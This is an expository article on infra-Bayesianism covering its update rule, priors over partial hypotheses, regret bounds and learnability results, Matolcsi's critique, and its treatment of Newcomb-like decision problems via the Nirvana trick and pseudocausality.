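A hypothesis for an agent that acts must also specify how outcomes depend on the agent's actions. Gelb therefore uses a "law", which assigns a set to each of the agent's possible policies. Appel and Kosoy explain why this is better than a list of environments. Suppose the list contains one environment that always produces outcome 0 and another that always produces outcome 1. Adding a third, which produces 0 if the agent takes action 0 and 1 if it takes action 1, lengthens the list without changing the law, because whichever action the agent takes,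 the third environment behaves exactly like one of the other two.

### Beliefs as a way of valuing options

An equivalent description doesn't mention sets at all. Let h(f) be the value the agent gives to a list of rewards f. For a Bayesian, h is linear, since the expected value of a mixture is the average of the expected values. For an infra-Bayesian, it is concave:

h(p f + (1 − p) g) ≥ p h(f) + (1 − p) h(g).

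The mixture can be worth more than the average because f and g may have different worst cases, like the tickets on blue and on yellow in Ellsberg's urn. The function h is also monotone, so raising some of the rewards never lowers the value.

Kosoy explains on AXRP that a theorem called Legendre–Fenchel duality connects the two descriptions. Every set of pairs gives a concave, monotone function, and every such function comes from a set of pairs, given some technical conditions. She finds the functions more elegant, because a probability distribution is useful only for computing expected values.

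The update rule is also shorter in this form. Write h(f, g) for the value of receiving f if O happens and g if it doesn't. After observing O, the value of f is

h(f | O) = [h(f, g) − h(0, g)] / [h(1, g) − h(0, g)].

In the coin game, h(0, g) is 0.25 and h(1, g) is 0.75. Always saying "tails" has a value of 0.5, so saying "tails" after heads is worth (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5, as before.

If the agent has a single distribution P, then h(f, g) is P(O) times the expected value of f given O, plus a term for g. The term for g cancels in both the numerator and the denominator, so a Bayesian never has to think about g. P(O) also cancels, which leaves the expected value of f given O. Conditionalization is therefore a special case of the rule.

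### A prior over partial hypotheses

Suppose that an agent has several hypotheses, with value functions h₁, h₂ and so on, and that its prior gives them weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Its overall value for f is the weighted average

h(f) = w₁ h₁(f) + w₂ h₂(f) + …

The agent finds the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages the results. It could equally well combine the hypotheses into one set by taking the weighted average of every possible choice of one member from each.

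This is why an infra-Bayesian doesn't always prepare for the worst world it can imagine. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to COPY and 0.1 to the hypothesis that anything may happen, whatever it does. Every plan has a worst case of 0 under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis doesn't affect which plan is best. The agent says what the coin shows, just as it would if it were certain of COPY. If it had instead put both hypotheses into a single set without weights, every plan would have a worst case of 0, and it would have no reason to prefer one to another.

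A pessimistic hypothesis affects the agent's choices if some options are safer than others. Suppose a bet is certain to win $1 under one hypothesis and could lose $1 under another, while declining it costs nothing. If the hypotheses have weights 0.9 and 0.1, the bet is worth 80 cents and the agent accepts. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the bet is worth −20 cents and the agent declines. A hypothesis can also limit how likely a danger is. For example, it might cap the probability of an earthquake tomorrow at one in ten thousand and leave everything else about earthquakes open. An agent with this hypothesis prepares for a risk of one in ten thousand.

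So the agent's caution depends heavily on its prior. It averages two distributions if they are separate hypotheses, but prepares for the worse one if they are in the same set. The mathematics doesn't determine which treatment is right for a particular uncertainty.

### Bayes' theorem for partial hypotheses

When a Bayesian updates, she multiplies her credence in each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observation, and then rescales. The infra-Bayesian version has the same form. For each hypothesis i, let

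qᵢ = hᵢ(1, g) − hᵢ(0, g).

This is how much difference it makes, according to hypothesis i, whether the agent gets the highest or the lowest reward after observing O. By the update rule, hᵢ(f, g) − hᵢ(0, g) equals qᵢ × hᵢ(f | O). Putting the weighted average into the same rule therefore gives

h(f | O) = [w₁ q₁ h₁(f | O) + w₂ q₂ h₂(f | O) + …] / [w₁ q₁ + w₂ q₂ + …].

The agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by qᵢ. If a hypothesis is a single distribution, qᵢ is the probability it gave to O, and the update follows ordinary Bayes' theorem.

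For other hypotheses, qᵢ also depends on g. Suppose an agent starts with equal weights on two hypotheses. Under the first, the next bit is certain to be 0, and under the second, anything may happen. If the next bit is 0, q₁ is 1 and q₂ equals the reward the agent would have received if the bit had been 1.

| Reward if the bit had been 1 | q for "anything may happen" | New weight of "the bit is 0" |
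|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

A Bayesian whose second hypothesis was a fair coin would always end up assigning probability 2/3 to the first hypothesis. The infra-Bayesian may become certain of the first hypothesis or learn nothing, depending on what it would have gained from an event that didn't happen.

The new weights make sense as measures of how much each hypothesis matters to the agent's current decision, but it would be a mistake to read them as degrees of confidence. If a 1 would have yielded nothing, the second hypothesis already had its worst possible result in that branch. Nothing the agent does after a 0 can improve that worst case, so the agent can ignore the hypothesis. If a 1 would have yielded the maximum, the worst case is one of the possible outcomes after the 0, and the hypothesis matters as much as before.

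### What the update depends on

Two Bayesians with the same prior who make the same observation will have the same posterior, even if they want opposite things. This isn't true of infra-Bayesians, because g depends on the agent's utility function.

It also depends on what the agent would have done elsewhere. Suppose that, by mistake, the agent would have said "heads" if the coin had landed tails. The constants are then 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After the coin lands heads, the worst case is 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails". The agent should now say "heads", although the coin, the rewards and the observation have not changed.

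Because of this dependence, an agent can seem to update in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, two distributions gave the observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. If the agent would have received no reward after any other observation, both constants are 0. The second distribution then can't give any option a value above 0.01, so it is usually the worst case, and the agent plans mainly for the distribution that the evidence counts against by 50 to 1. Its original plan required this, because the worst case was always a world where the only rewarding branch was improbable. The evidence would have counted in the normal way if the two distributions had been separate hypotheses with prior weights, so two possibilities should not be in the same set if the agent is meant to learn which is true.

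The update rule also requires extra computation. As adamShimi notes, it lets an agent make decisions one at a time and still follow the plan it would have committed to at the start, but it doesn't include a method for computing the rewards in the branches that didn't happen. In a long interaction, those branches may vastly outnumber the ones the agent sees. An agent that could work out its entire policy in advance would not need to update.

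The update's dependence on utility is a serious drawback for someone who wants a posterior to be a summary of the evidence that people with different aims can share. It matters less to Kosoy, who thinks that standards for belief should come from standards for action.

### Dynamic consistency in economics

Many economists accept consequentialism, the principle that a person's choice after an observation should depend only on what can still happen. A maximin agent who makes Ellsberg's choices can't always be both consequentialist and dynamically consistent. Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets preserve both properties but rule out Ellsberg's choices, whereas infra-Bayesians give up consequentialism.

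In 1993, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler considered rules for comparing two options after an event. These rules fix what the person would have received if the event had not happened. Each option, combined with that fixed outcome, forms a complete plan, and the person's original preferences are applied to the two plans. The infra-Bayesian rule makes the same comparison.

In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a different way to make maximin dynamically consistent, in which the agent conditionalizes only some of the distributions in its set. Which ones it keeps depends on the observation, the options it had, and the plan it chose. For example, in the version of the coin game where saying "heads" on heads pays 0.2 in REVERSE HEADS, an agent whose set contains every mixture of the two environments could respond to seeing heads by discarding the mixtures that give REVERSE HEADS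 a weight below 0.2. Saying "tails" then has a worst case of 0.2, the same as saying "heads", so the agent can follow its plan.

After updating, Hanany and Klibanoff's agent still has an ordinary credal set, which is simpler than a set of pairs. But their condition only requires the planned option to remain one of the best. The infra-Bayesian rule preserves the ranking of all the options, as long as the agent's plan for the other branches stays the same, so in the altered game saying "tails" remains strictly better than saying "heads". Both approaches use information about branches that didn't happen, so an economist who insists on consequentialism will reject both.

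Joe Halpern and Samantha Leung attach a weight to each probability distribution in a set and update the weights by likelihood. A commenter on Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* points out that each weighted distribution corresponds to exactly one contribution, whose total mass is the weight. But Halpern and Leung choose the option with the smallest worst-case weighted regret. An option's regret under a distribution is how far it falls short of the best option for that distribution. A proponent of infra-Bayesianism replied that minimising worst-case regret in this way doesn't work well for agents that have to learn.

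On AXRP, Kosoy says that she took the basic idea of convex sets from imprecise probability. She thinks the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is its connection with reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act using rewards.

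## What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

An agent that follows the infra-Bayesian update rule keeps to the plan it made at the start, but this doesn't ensure that the plan will work well when one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Learning theorists measure how well a learner does by its regret, which is the difference between what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis and what it actually obtains.

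### Regret against a guarantee

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each hypothesis is a single environment, which assigns a probability to each possible observation after any history of actions and observations. A policy's regret in an environment is the highest expected total reward any policy could get there, minus the policy's own expected total reward. Bayesian regret is the average regret across environments, weighted by the learner's prior.

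An infra-Bayesian hypothesis H allows many environments. Let V_H(π) be the lowest expected total reward that a policy π gets in any of them. The regret of π for H is

max { V_H(π′) : π′ is any policy } − V_H(π).

If H allows only one environment, this is ordinary regret. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* calls the average over a prior on hypotheses "infra-regret".

Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, and each press pays $1 or nothing. Under hypothesis H_A, button A pays with probability at least 0.6 on every press, whatever has happened before, and there is no constraint on B's payouts. Hypothesis H_B is the same with the buttons swapped. An agent that knew H_A was true could guarantee an average of 60 cents a press by always choosing A. It couldn't guarantee more, because A might pay exactly 60% of the time and B might never pay.

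Suppose that A pays exactly 60% of the time, and that B pays for certain on half the rounds, in a pattern as irregular as coin tosses. Someone who knew the pattern would press B on those rounds and A on the others, averaging 80 cents a round. Nobody can learn such a pattern, so every learner has an ordinary regret of at least 20 cents a round forever. But an agent that always presses A has no regret for H_A. This is a good reason not to measure a learner against the best policy for each environment separately, as Halpern and Leung's worst-case regret does.

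The disadvantage is that regret for H_A doesn't count missed opportunities. If B paid every time, an agent that always pressed A would give up 40 cents a round, but its regret for H_A would still be zero. The agent has a reason to try B only if another of its hypotheses guarantees something about B.

### Two buttons and an adversary

Suppose the agent will press a button 10,000 times and knows only that H_A or H_B is true. It is trying to match a guarantee of $6,000. One simple policy is to press A until its winnings fall $200 short of 60 cents a press, and then press B for the rest.

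If H_B is true, the agent falls at most about $200 behind before it switches, and from then on it averages at least 60 cents. If H_A is true, only bad luck can make it switch. The probability of this is at most 1 in 2,980, by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for martingales. A mistaken switch costs at most $6,000, so the regret for H_A is at most about $2.

An adversary who controls everything the hypotheses leave open can't do much about this. Under H_B, he might make A pay on each of the first 5,000 presses and never again. The agent is then $2,000 ahead, so it presses A another 3,667 times for nothing before it gives up. But the adversary had to give the agent that surplus in order to mislead it, and the agent still ends up with an expected total of about $5,800.

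With a million presses and a margin of $2,000, the same reasoning gives a regret of at most about $2,000, compared with a guarantee of $600,000. The number of presses has grown a hundredfold but the regret only tenfold, so the regret per press falls from 2 cents to 0.2 cents. Learning theorists write this as regret of order √N, where N is the number of rounds.

The agent may never find out which hypothesis is true. If both buttons pay 60% of the time, it will press A forever, but knowing the true hypothesis would not increase its payoff.

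Problems of this kind are called bandits, after slot machines. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a proof for every bandit with finitely many actions, whatever credal set each action has. The agent usually chooses the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often.

### Learnability and traps

A class of hypotheses is learnable if an agent, given enough time, can make its average regret per round as small as it likes for every hypothesis in the class. The formal definition uses a discount rate γ. A reward t rounds from now counts for γ^t of its value, so with γ at 0.99 the agent cares about roughly the next hundred rounds. The class is learnable if there is a policy for each γ such that the average regret goes to 0 for every hypothesis as γ approaches 1.

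Suppose an agent gives each hypothesis in a learnable class a positive prior weight and follows the best policy for that prior. As γ approaches 1, its average regret over the prior goes to 0. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 can have at most 100 times the average regret, so the regret for each hypothesis goes to 0 too. The same argument works for ordinary Bayesian agents.

Proponents of infra-Bayesianism defend putting probabilities on hypotheses even when none of them fully describes the world. They argue that one of the hypotheses may still be a rough description that is true but incomplete. They also see a prior as a way to demand low regret for simple hypotheses while tolerating more for complicated ones, which take longer to learn.

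Some classes are not learnable because they contain traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. For example, a class might contain two environments in which the agent's first move is left or right. In one, moving left gives the highest reward forever and moving right gives no reward forever. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that picks at random loses, on average, half of all possible reward in each environment, and any other policy does worse in one of them. A longer life doesn't help, because the first move determines all later rewards.

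An agent whose prior favours the first environment will move left. This may be sensible, but if the agent is wrong, it can't learn from its mistake. Since a single environment also counts as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, infra-Bayesians have the same problem. Matolcsi notes that neither theory has a good account of what to do when there may be traps, although the real world is full of them, most obviously death.

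The theorems therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the broadest result Matolcsi reports, due to Kosoy, the world has finitely many hidden states, and a credal set limits where each action may lead from each state. The class of hypotheses is learnable if, under every hypothesis, the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever an adversary does within those limits. According to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an agent can also use a model with such credal sets in place of a more detailed one. The agent merges many detailed states into one, ignores their differences, and still has a performance guarantee for the detailed model.

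### Infinitely many options

An agent with a finite number of policies could treat each one as a slot machine and try them all. Kosoy considers this blind trial and error, which misses the point of learning, because the agent doesn't use any regularities in the world. This approach also fails when there are infinitely many policies.

In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proves a bound for some problems of this kind. In one of her examples, a planner sets the traffic lights in a small city every day. One road takes residents to the beach, another takes them to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema trips can change from day to day for any reason, including the lights.

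Each hypothesis about this city fixes two numbers and lets an adversary choose the split. The usual theory of random bandits doesn't apply, because a given setting of the lights need not have the same results every day. The usual theory of adversarial bandits doesn't apply either, because with infinitely many settings it requires results to vary smoothly with the setting, and drivers may abruptly change their habits when a red light gets too long.

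Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed payoff, uses the best option for that hypothesis until the data rule out part of the list, and then chooses again. It is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each one. The agent loses nothing if the payoffs match the guarantee, and any shortfall is evidence against that hypothesis. The policy for the two buttons works similarly.

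Leaving out logarithms and a smaller term, the regret after N rounds is at most of order

(R / S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N.

D_Z is the dimension of the space that describes the hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent constraints that each hypothesis puts on the average outcome. R and S describe the geometry of the problem. For example, S is small when the constraints only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes. The number of options doesn't appear in the bound.

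The theorem assumes that the unknown parameters enter the constraints linearly and that the constraints are equations. The planner's hypotheses may fix the average number of leisure trips, but they may not merely put a lower limit on it. Kosoy shows that this restriction is hard to avoid. For one family of hypotheses that are essentially inequalities, where each option is a direction in D-dimensional space, every learner's regret is at least of order

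N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)).

This is √N when D is 5, but N^0.98 when D is 101. At the second rate, ignoring constants, ten billion rounds would reduce the regret per round by only 37%. The hypotheses about the two buttons are also inequalities, but with two options the agent can try both. The restriction matters because much of what people know about the world takes the form of inequalities, such as that a bridge will hold at least ten tonnes.

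Regret can also grow much more slowly, with a bound proportional to log N instead of √N, if there is a clear enough gap between good and bad options. Kosoy applies this bound to repeated zero-sum games in which the learner doesn't know the payoffs. But with two moves for each player, the coefficient is about 2,600 even before dividing by the size of the gap, so the bound falls below √N only after roughly three billion rounds.

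In these problems, the constraints are the same in every round. In 2020, Yi Tian and colleagues studied games in which both players' moves change the state of play, as in chess. The learner plays many episodes against an opponent who may do anything. Tian and colleagues presented their result as game theory, but Kosoy reads it as an infra-Bayesian bound, because the states that the opponent can bring about form a credal set. The bound on regret grows as N^(2/3), where N is the number of episodes, and as the cube root of the number of actions. For 10,000 episodes, N^(2/3) is about 464 and √N is 100. Neither result implies the other, because Kosoy's allows infinitely many options and their result allows the state to change.

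### A general measure of difficulty

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) look for a single quantity that measures how hard any class of hypotheses is to learn. They start from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary bandits and reinforcement learning.

A learner has a best guess about the results of its actions. Some rival hypotheses predict almost the same results, to within a distance ε, for the actions the learner is likely to take. If one of these rivals is true, the learner won't find out soon and may be missing a much better action. The coefficient, dec(ε), is the largest loss the learner risks in this way, even with the safest possible mixture of actions.

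In *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023), the main bound on regret after T rounds is, without logarithms and constants,

T × dec(ε) + √(T × E), where ε = √(E / T)

and E is the learner's total error in estimating the results of its actions. Suppose E stays about the same as T grows. If dec(ε) is proportional to ε, the regret is of order √T. If it is proportional only to the square root of ε, the regret is of order T^(3/4).

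Appel and Kosoy replace the reward that a rival hypothesis predicts with the reward it guarantees, and they measure how far the guess is from the rival's credal set. The version they build on excludes rivals beyond the distance ε, but they soften this cut-off, so a rival whose squared distance is twice the limit still counts for half its regret.

In the announcement *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, Kosoy describes the original decision-estimation theory as the most general known theory of regret bounds for these problems, but says the infra-Bayesian bounds are not quite as tight. The algorithm that achieves the infra-Bayesian bounds forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does.

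Partial hypotheses can also help a learner that only makes predictions. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the learner may name several possible outcomes. Its prediction is correct if one of them happens and the true hypothesis allows all of them. For example, if every second bit is 0 and the others may be anything, "0 or 1" is a correct prediction for the seventh bit but a mistake for the eighth.

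The learner may not notice such a mistake, because seeing that the eighth bit is 0 doesn't show that 1 was impossible. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable number of mistakes in N predictions is always either a constant, √N or N, depending on the class of hypotheses. For 10,000 predictions, that could mean a handful of mistakes, about a hundred, or a mistake nearly every time.

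### When the hypotheses leave too much out

All these results assume that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Infra-Bayesians hope that this assumption will be easier to satisfy than realizability, but an agent may still be in a world that its hypotheses describe badly. Matolcsi asks what low regret would guarantee in that case.

His first example is about ordinary learners. An agent has one button that costs $1 to press and another that is free, and it sees a 0 or a 1 after each press. Under all its hypotheses, the bits are independent. It presses the costly button as long as the bits follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and presses the free one forever after the first exception. If the bits are fair coin tosses, it expects to press the costly button only twice (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …). Its regret is very low for every hypothesis in the class, but if the bits do follow the pattern, it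 loses $1 a round forever.

Matolcsi admits that this policy is contrived, but it is a counterexample to the idea that an agent with low regret for all its hypotheses must also behave sensibly when none of them is true. If the alternating pattern were added to the hypothesis class, the same problem would arise with some other pattern.

Partial hypotheses do better here. Suppose each 1 also costs the agent $10, whatever it presses, and the bit is 1 exactly when its position is square-free, meaning that no square number above 1 divides it. This pattern is too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe in full. But they include the true partial hypothesis that every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0 and the others may be anything.

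A policy might press the costly button as long as the bits follow the square-free pattern. Under the partial hypothesis, an adversary could make up to 66.7% of the bits 1s, but only 60.8% of positions are square-free. To exploit this policy, the adversary would have to give up about 59 cents a round to gain $1. That trade is worth making, so the policy has a regret of about 41 cents a round, and an agent with low regret can't behave this way.

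If each 1 cost $20 instead, the adversary would have to give up $1.17 to gain $1, so he wouldn't do it, and the flawed policy would count as good. The agent's protection therefore depends on its hypotheses explaining most of the good things that happen to it. In Matolcsi's illustration, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns and expects the worst from everything else. If it then has more good luck than any of its hypotheses can account for, the theory allows it to touch the stove.

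One proposed solution is a hypothesis that the stove burns and that the average loss from everything else stays below some bound. Matolcsi thinks this fails because the average has to cover some period. If the period is fixed, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will refute every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to include the discount rate, and then the class of hypotheses may not be learnable. For example, an agent might suspect that a stove turns things to gold once it has burned someone for half a lifetime, but it could test this only by getting burned for half its life.

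Standard Bayesians can also handle the simplest case. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff induction learns that every second bit is 0, even if no program could produce the other bits. Matolcsi reports that it is an open question whether it would also learn the pattern if every second bit were 0 only with a fixed probability, such as 90%. An infra-Bayesian agent can include either regularity among its hypotheses without needing an uncomputable prior.

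### Matolcsi's general criticism

Matolcsi concluded that the provable guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments were "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. He had studied the theory for several months with Kosoy as his mentor, and in 2023 he also published a critical review of the whole approach.

His main complaint was that the theory had many definitions and conjectures but few results. He found almost no desirable property that anyone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which plans using Solomonoff induction. He didn't blame Kosoy for this, since the problems are hard and only two people had been working on them for a few years. But he advised newcomers to try their own ideas before spending months on the formalism. He was more positive about the theory's treatment of problems in which the environment predicts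 the agent.

In the discussion that followed, Kosoy described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a standard for algorithms to meet, not an algorithm itself. She cited Tian and colleagues' result and her own forthcoming work on bandits as evidence that algorithms can meet it for natural classes of hypotheses. She also thought it very likely that a good algorithm exists for worlds with hidden states, although nobody had proposed one.

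The thesis and the two 2025 papers partly answer the complaint about results. They give rates of learning, whereas earlier work had mostly proved that learning is possible, and they cover infinitely many options. They don't address traps, which Matolcsi considered the most serious flaw in AIXI as a model of a real agent. He also objected that a prior broad enough for general use would be uncomputable and slow to learn from. Kosoy's thesis leaves computing time to future work, and Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only simple problems.

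Matolcsi also doubted that real agents are close enough to the ideal for the theory to matter. The case for studying ideal agents relies on examples like chess. Nobody can compute perfect play, but we can prove that a perfect player won't fall for a beginner's trap, and we can expect a strong player to avoid it too. Matolcsi replied that Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind on new evidence, but that knowing how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ wouldn't have helped British generals predict his movements. He expects the first dangerous AI systems to be a jumble of heuristics too.

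He describes Kosoy as hoping either that people will build advanced AI on principles they understand, or that a better theory of deep learning will show which ideal deep learning approximates. He is sceptical of both. Kosoy's bandit algorithm is a small step towards the first, because its designer can state what it will achieve and under what assumptions. It provides no evidence about whether a trained neural network approximates an infra-Bayesian agent.

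## Environments that predict the agent

In learning theory, an environment responds to what an agent has done so far, but some real environments also respond to what the agent would do. A lender who expects a customer not to repay will refuse the loan, so the customer never gets the chance to prove him right or wrong. Philosophers study such cases with thought experiments about predictors like Omega, which played against Bob and Ingrid.

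### Newcomb's problem

Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before you arrived, Omega put the million in B if it predicted that you would one-box, and otherwise left B empty.

Causal decision theorists recommend two-boxing because your choice can't change what is already in B, and taking A as well gets you an extra $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theorists compare the results you should expect conditional on each choice. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor is 99% accurate. The expected payoff is then 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on one-boxing, and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on two-boxing, so evidential decision theorists recommend one-boxing.

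Now suppose Omega is never wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent might try to represent the problem with two environments, one where B is full and one where it is empty.

| | B full | B empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under maximin, the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Two of the results in the table can't happen, because they require Omega to be wrong. But neither of these environments can exclude them, because an environment responds only to the agent's actions and can't depend on its policy, which is its complete plan for every situation.

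The agent can avoid the difficulty here by using a single environment in which one-boxing pays $1 million and two-boxing pays $1,000, because it doesn't see inside B until it has chosen. This doesn't work for a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Someone who would pay gains $4,950 on average, and someone who would refuse gains nothing. But when the coin lands tails you don't do anything, so the environment has no action to respond to.

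### The Nirvana trick

Appel and Kosoy found a way to represent such problems with ordinary environments.

1. For each policy the agent might have, the hypothesis contains an environment in which Omega has predicted that policy and acted accordingly.
2. If the agent ever does something that contradicts the prediction, it goes to "Nirvana", where it gets the best possible reward.
3. The agent chooses its policy by maximin.

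In Newcomb's problem, this gives a different table.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent now one-boxes. Appel and Kosoy imagine an adversary, Murphy, who looks at the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment for it. Murphy doesn't want the agent to reach Nirvana, so he picks the environment where Omega predicted correctly. The agent's policy therefore affects which environment it faces, even though each environment responds only to the agent's actions.

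Nirvana can be an infinite reward, or the highest ordinary reward in every round from then on. If the reward is infinite, any chance of contradicting the prediction makes an environment infinitely good, so that environment is never the worst case. But this works only if the agent can't randomise. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one box and two would have some chance of contradicting either prediction, so its worst case would seem infinitely good.

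The finite version is mathematically simpler, but *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a companion post, explains that it fails if Omega's prediction is about a situation that is very improbable or far in the future. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads only 1% of the time, the game is played once, and Nirvana is worth $10,000. An agent who would pay expects $9,899 if Omega predicts correctly. If Omega wrongly predicts a refusal, the agent gets nothing on tails and reaches Nirvana on heads, for an expected $100. Because this is its worst case, the agent would rather accept $150 than play a game that is really worth $9,899 to it.

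### Branches that lose their probability

Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gives a later formulation that doesn't need Nirvana. It uses contributions, whose total can be less than 1, and treats the shortfall as the probability of a logical contradiction. A hidden state records the policy that Omega predicted, and the hypothesis leaves open which policy that is. The game continues normally unless the agent takes an action that contradicts the prediction, in which case that branch loses all its probability.

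Since Gelb works with losses, a branch with no probability adds nothing to the worst-case loss. The best possible outcome, with a loss of 0, also adds nothing, so in a single game giving a branch no probability is equivalent to the finite version of Nirvana. Gelb doesn't need a special outcome, though, because every supracontribution already includes the contribution that gives everything probability zero. In a later comment on the 2020 introduction, Appel wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack" to something that follows from stating the mathematics as elegantly as possible.

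Gelb applies this to a problem called XOR blackmail. There is a 1% chance that your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether you have termites and can predict what you will do. He sends you a letter saying that either you have no termites and will pay him $1,000, or you have termites and won't pay. He sends the letter only if it is true.

If you are someone who pays, you get the letter whenever you have no termites, but if you refuse, you get it only when you have them.

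| Your policy | Expected loss if he predicted "pay" | Expected loss if he predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The top-left figure is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000. In the bottom-left case, the letter arrives 99% of the time and the agent contradicts the prediction by refusing, leaving only the 1% chance of termites without a letter. Each policy's worst case is its expected loss when the blackmailer predicts correctly, so the agent refuses.

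Evidential decision theorists recommend paying, because once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that you have no termites. Causal decision theorists correctly refuse, but they do badly in Newcomb's problem, and both groups refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the best policy in all three problems. Gelb considers its method an approximation to functional decision theory, which also recommends the best policy in each case. Gelb thinks the infra-Bayesian version has the advantage of being precise enough to run as code in a learning agent.

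### Transparent Newcomb and pseudocausality

In transparent Newcomb, you can see what is in box B before you choose, so your policy has to specify what you do if B is empty and what you do if it is full.

In one version, Omega leaves B empty if and only if it predicts that you would two-box on seeing B empty. The best policy is to one-box if B is empty and two-box if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. The infra-Bayesian agent finds this policy. If Omega wrongly predicted that the agent would two-box on seeing B empty, Omega would leave B empty, and the agent would contradict the prediction by one-boxing.

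In another version, Omega fills B if and only if it predicts that you would one-box on seeing it full.

| If B is empty | If B is full | Result when Omega is right | Worst case for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| one-box | two-box | $0 | $0 |
| two-box | one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| two-box | two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the third policy, if Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would two-box when B is full, it leaves B empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The agent never sees B full, so it never contradicts the prediction, and the branch keeps all its probability. The third and fourth policies therefore have the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to choose the third, which would earn it $1 million.

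This version violates a condition that Gelb calls "pseudocausality". A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that every suboptimal policy differs from π* in some situation that can arise under the suboptimal policy. A situation can arise under a policy if it has a probability above zero when the agent follows that policy and Omega predicts correctly. In the table, neither of the two optimal policies, the first and the third, meets the condition. The second policy differs from the first, and the fourth from the third, only when B is full, and an agent following the second or fourth policy never sees a full B.

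Gelb proves that for pseudocausal problems, the agent's lowest achievable worst-case loss approaches the loss of the best policy as the agent gives more weight to the future. Policies that become optimal for the agent's hypothesis in this limit also become optimal for the real problem. The proof relies on repeated play. In any round where a wrong prediction would leave the agent worse off than under the best policy, the agent has some chance of contradicting it. Each such round removes at least a fixed share of the remaining probability, so a long series of them removes nearly all of it.

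A little noise makes the last version of transparent Newcomb pseudocausal. Suppose Omega fills B 1% of the time even when it predicts that the agent would two-box at a full B. An agent that would one-box has a 1% chance of contradicting that prediction in each round. The branch in which Omega keeps making this mistake has 37% of its probability left after 100 rounds and only 0.004% after 1,000. In the long run, the worst environment has to be one where Omega is nearly always right, so the agent's best policy is to one-box at a full B. In a single round, though, the third and fourth policies are still tied.

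Infinite rewards can handle the version without noise. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* allows an environment to give Nirvana an arbitrarily small positive probability. An infinite reward outweighs everything else even then, so wrong predictions are never the worst case. Appel and Kosoy admit that this makes the mathematics uglier, and the approach is also less closely connected to learning theory.

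### Should a learning agent succeed there?

Kosoy leans towards thinking that we shouldn't expect an agent to succeed in problems that aren't pseudocausal, though she calls this debatable. Success would require the agent to follow the best policy even after observing something its hypothesis rules out. But to learn, an agent has to discard a hypothesis that its observations contradict and act on the others.

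Kosoy also argues that some decision problems are unfair. For example, Omega could reward only people who choose the option that comes first alphabetically. Sensible agents would do badly, but this doesn't show that they are irrational. Decision theorists therefore need some criterion for which problems count, and Kosoy thinks pseudocausality should be part of that criterion because agents can't learn without it. She suspects there is an impossibility theorem to this effect but hasn't proved one.

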